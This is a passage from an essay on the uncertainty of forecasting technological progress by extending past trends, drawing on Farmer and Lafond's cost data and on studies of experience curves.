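Although the second estimate is much shorter, its range is proportionally far wider, because five years is too short to establish a trend. This is another reason to be cautious about the tight upper bounds implied by newer researchers' answers. Surveying thousands of them reduces the effect of individual errors of judgement, but not of errors they share because they have all watched the same few years.

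These ranges assume that the underlying trend never changes, so they leave out lasting acceleration. Farmer and Lafond did find breaks in trend in their data, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also found that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which widens the range further. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar module prices would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

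Measuring progress by effort instead of time would probably not narrow the range much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend a trend over time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, the two kinds of forecast missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond's cost records often have only 15 or 20 data points. These records can be used to test forecasts over years or a decade or two, but not over the 180 remaining years implied by 10% progress in 20 years.
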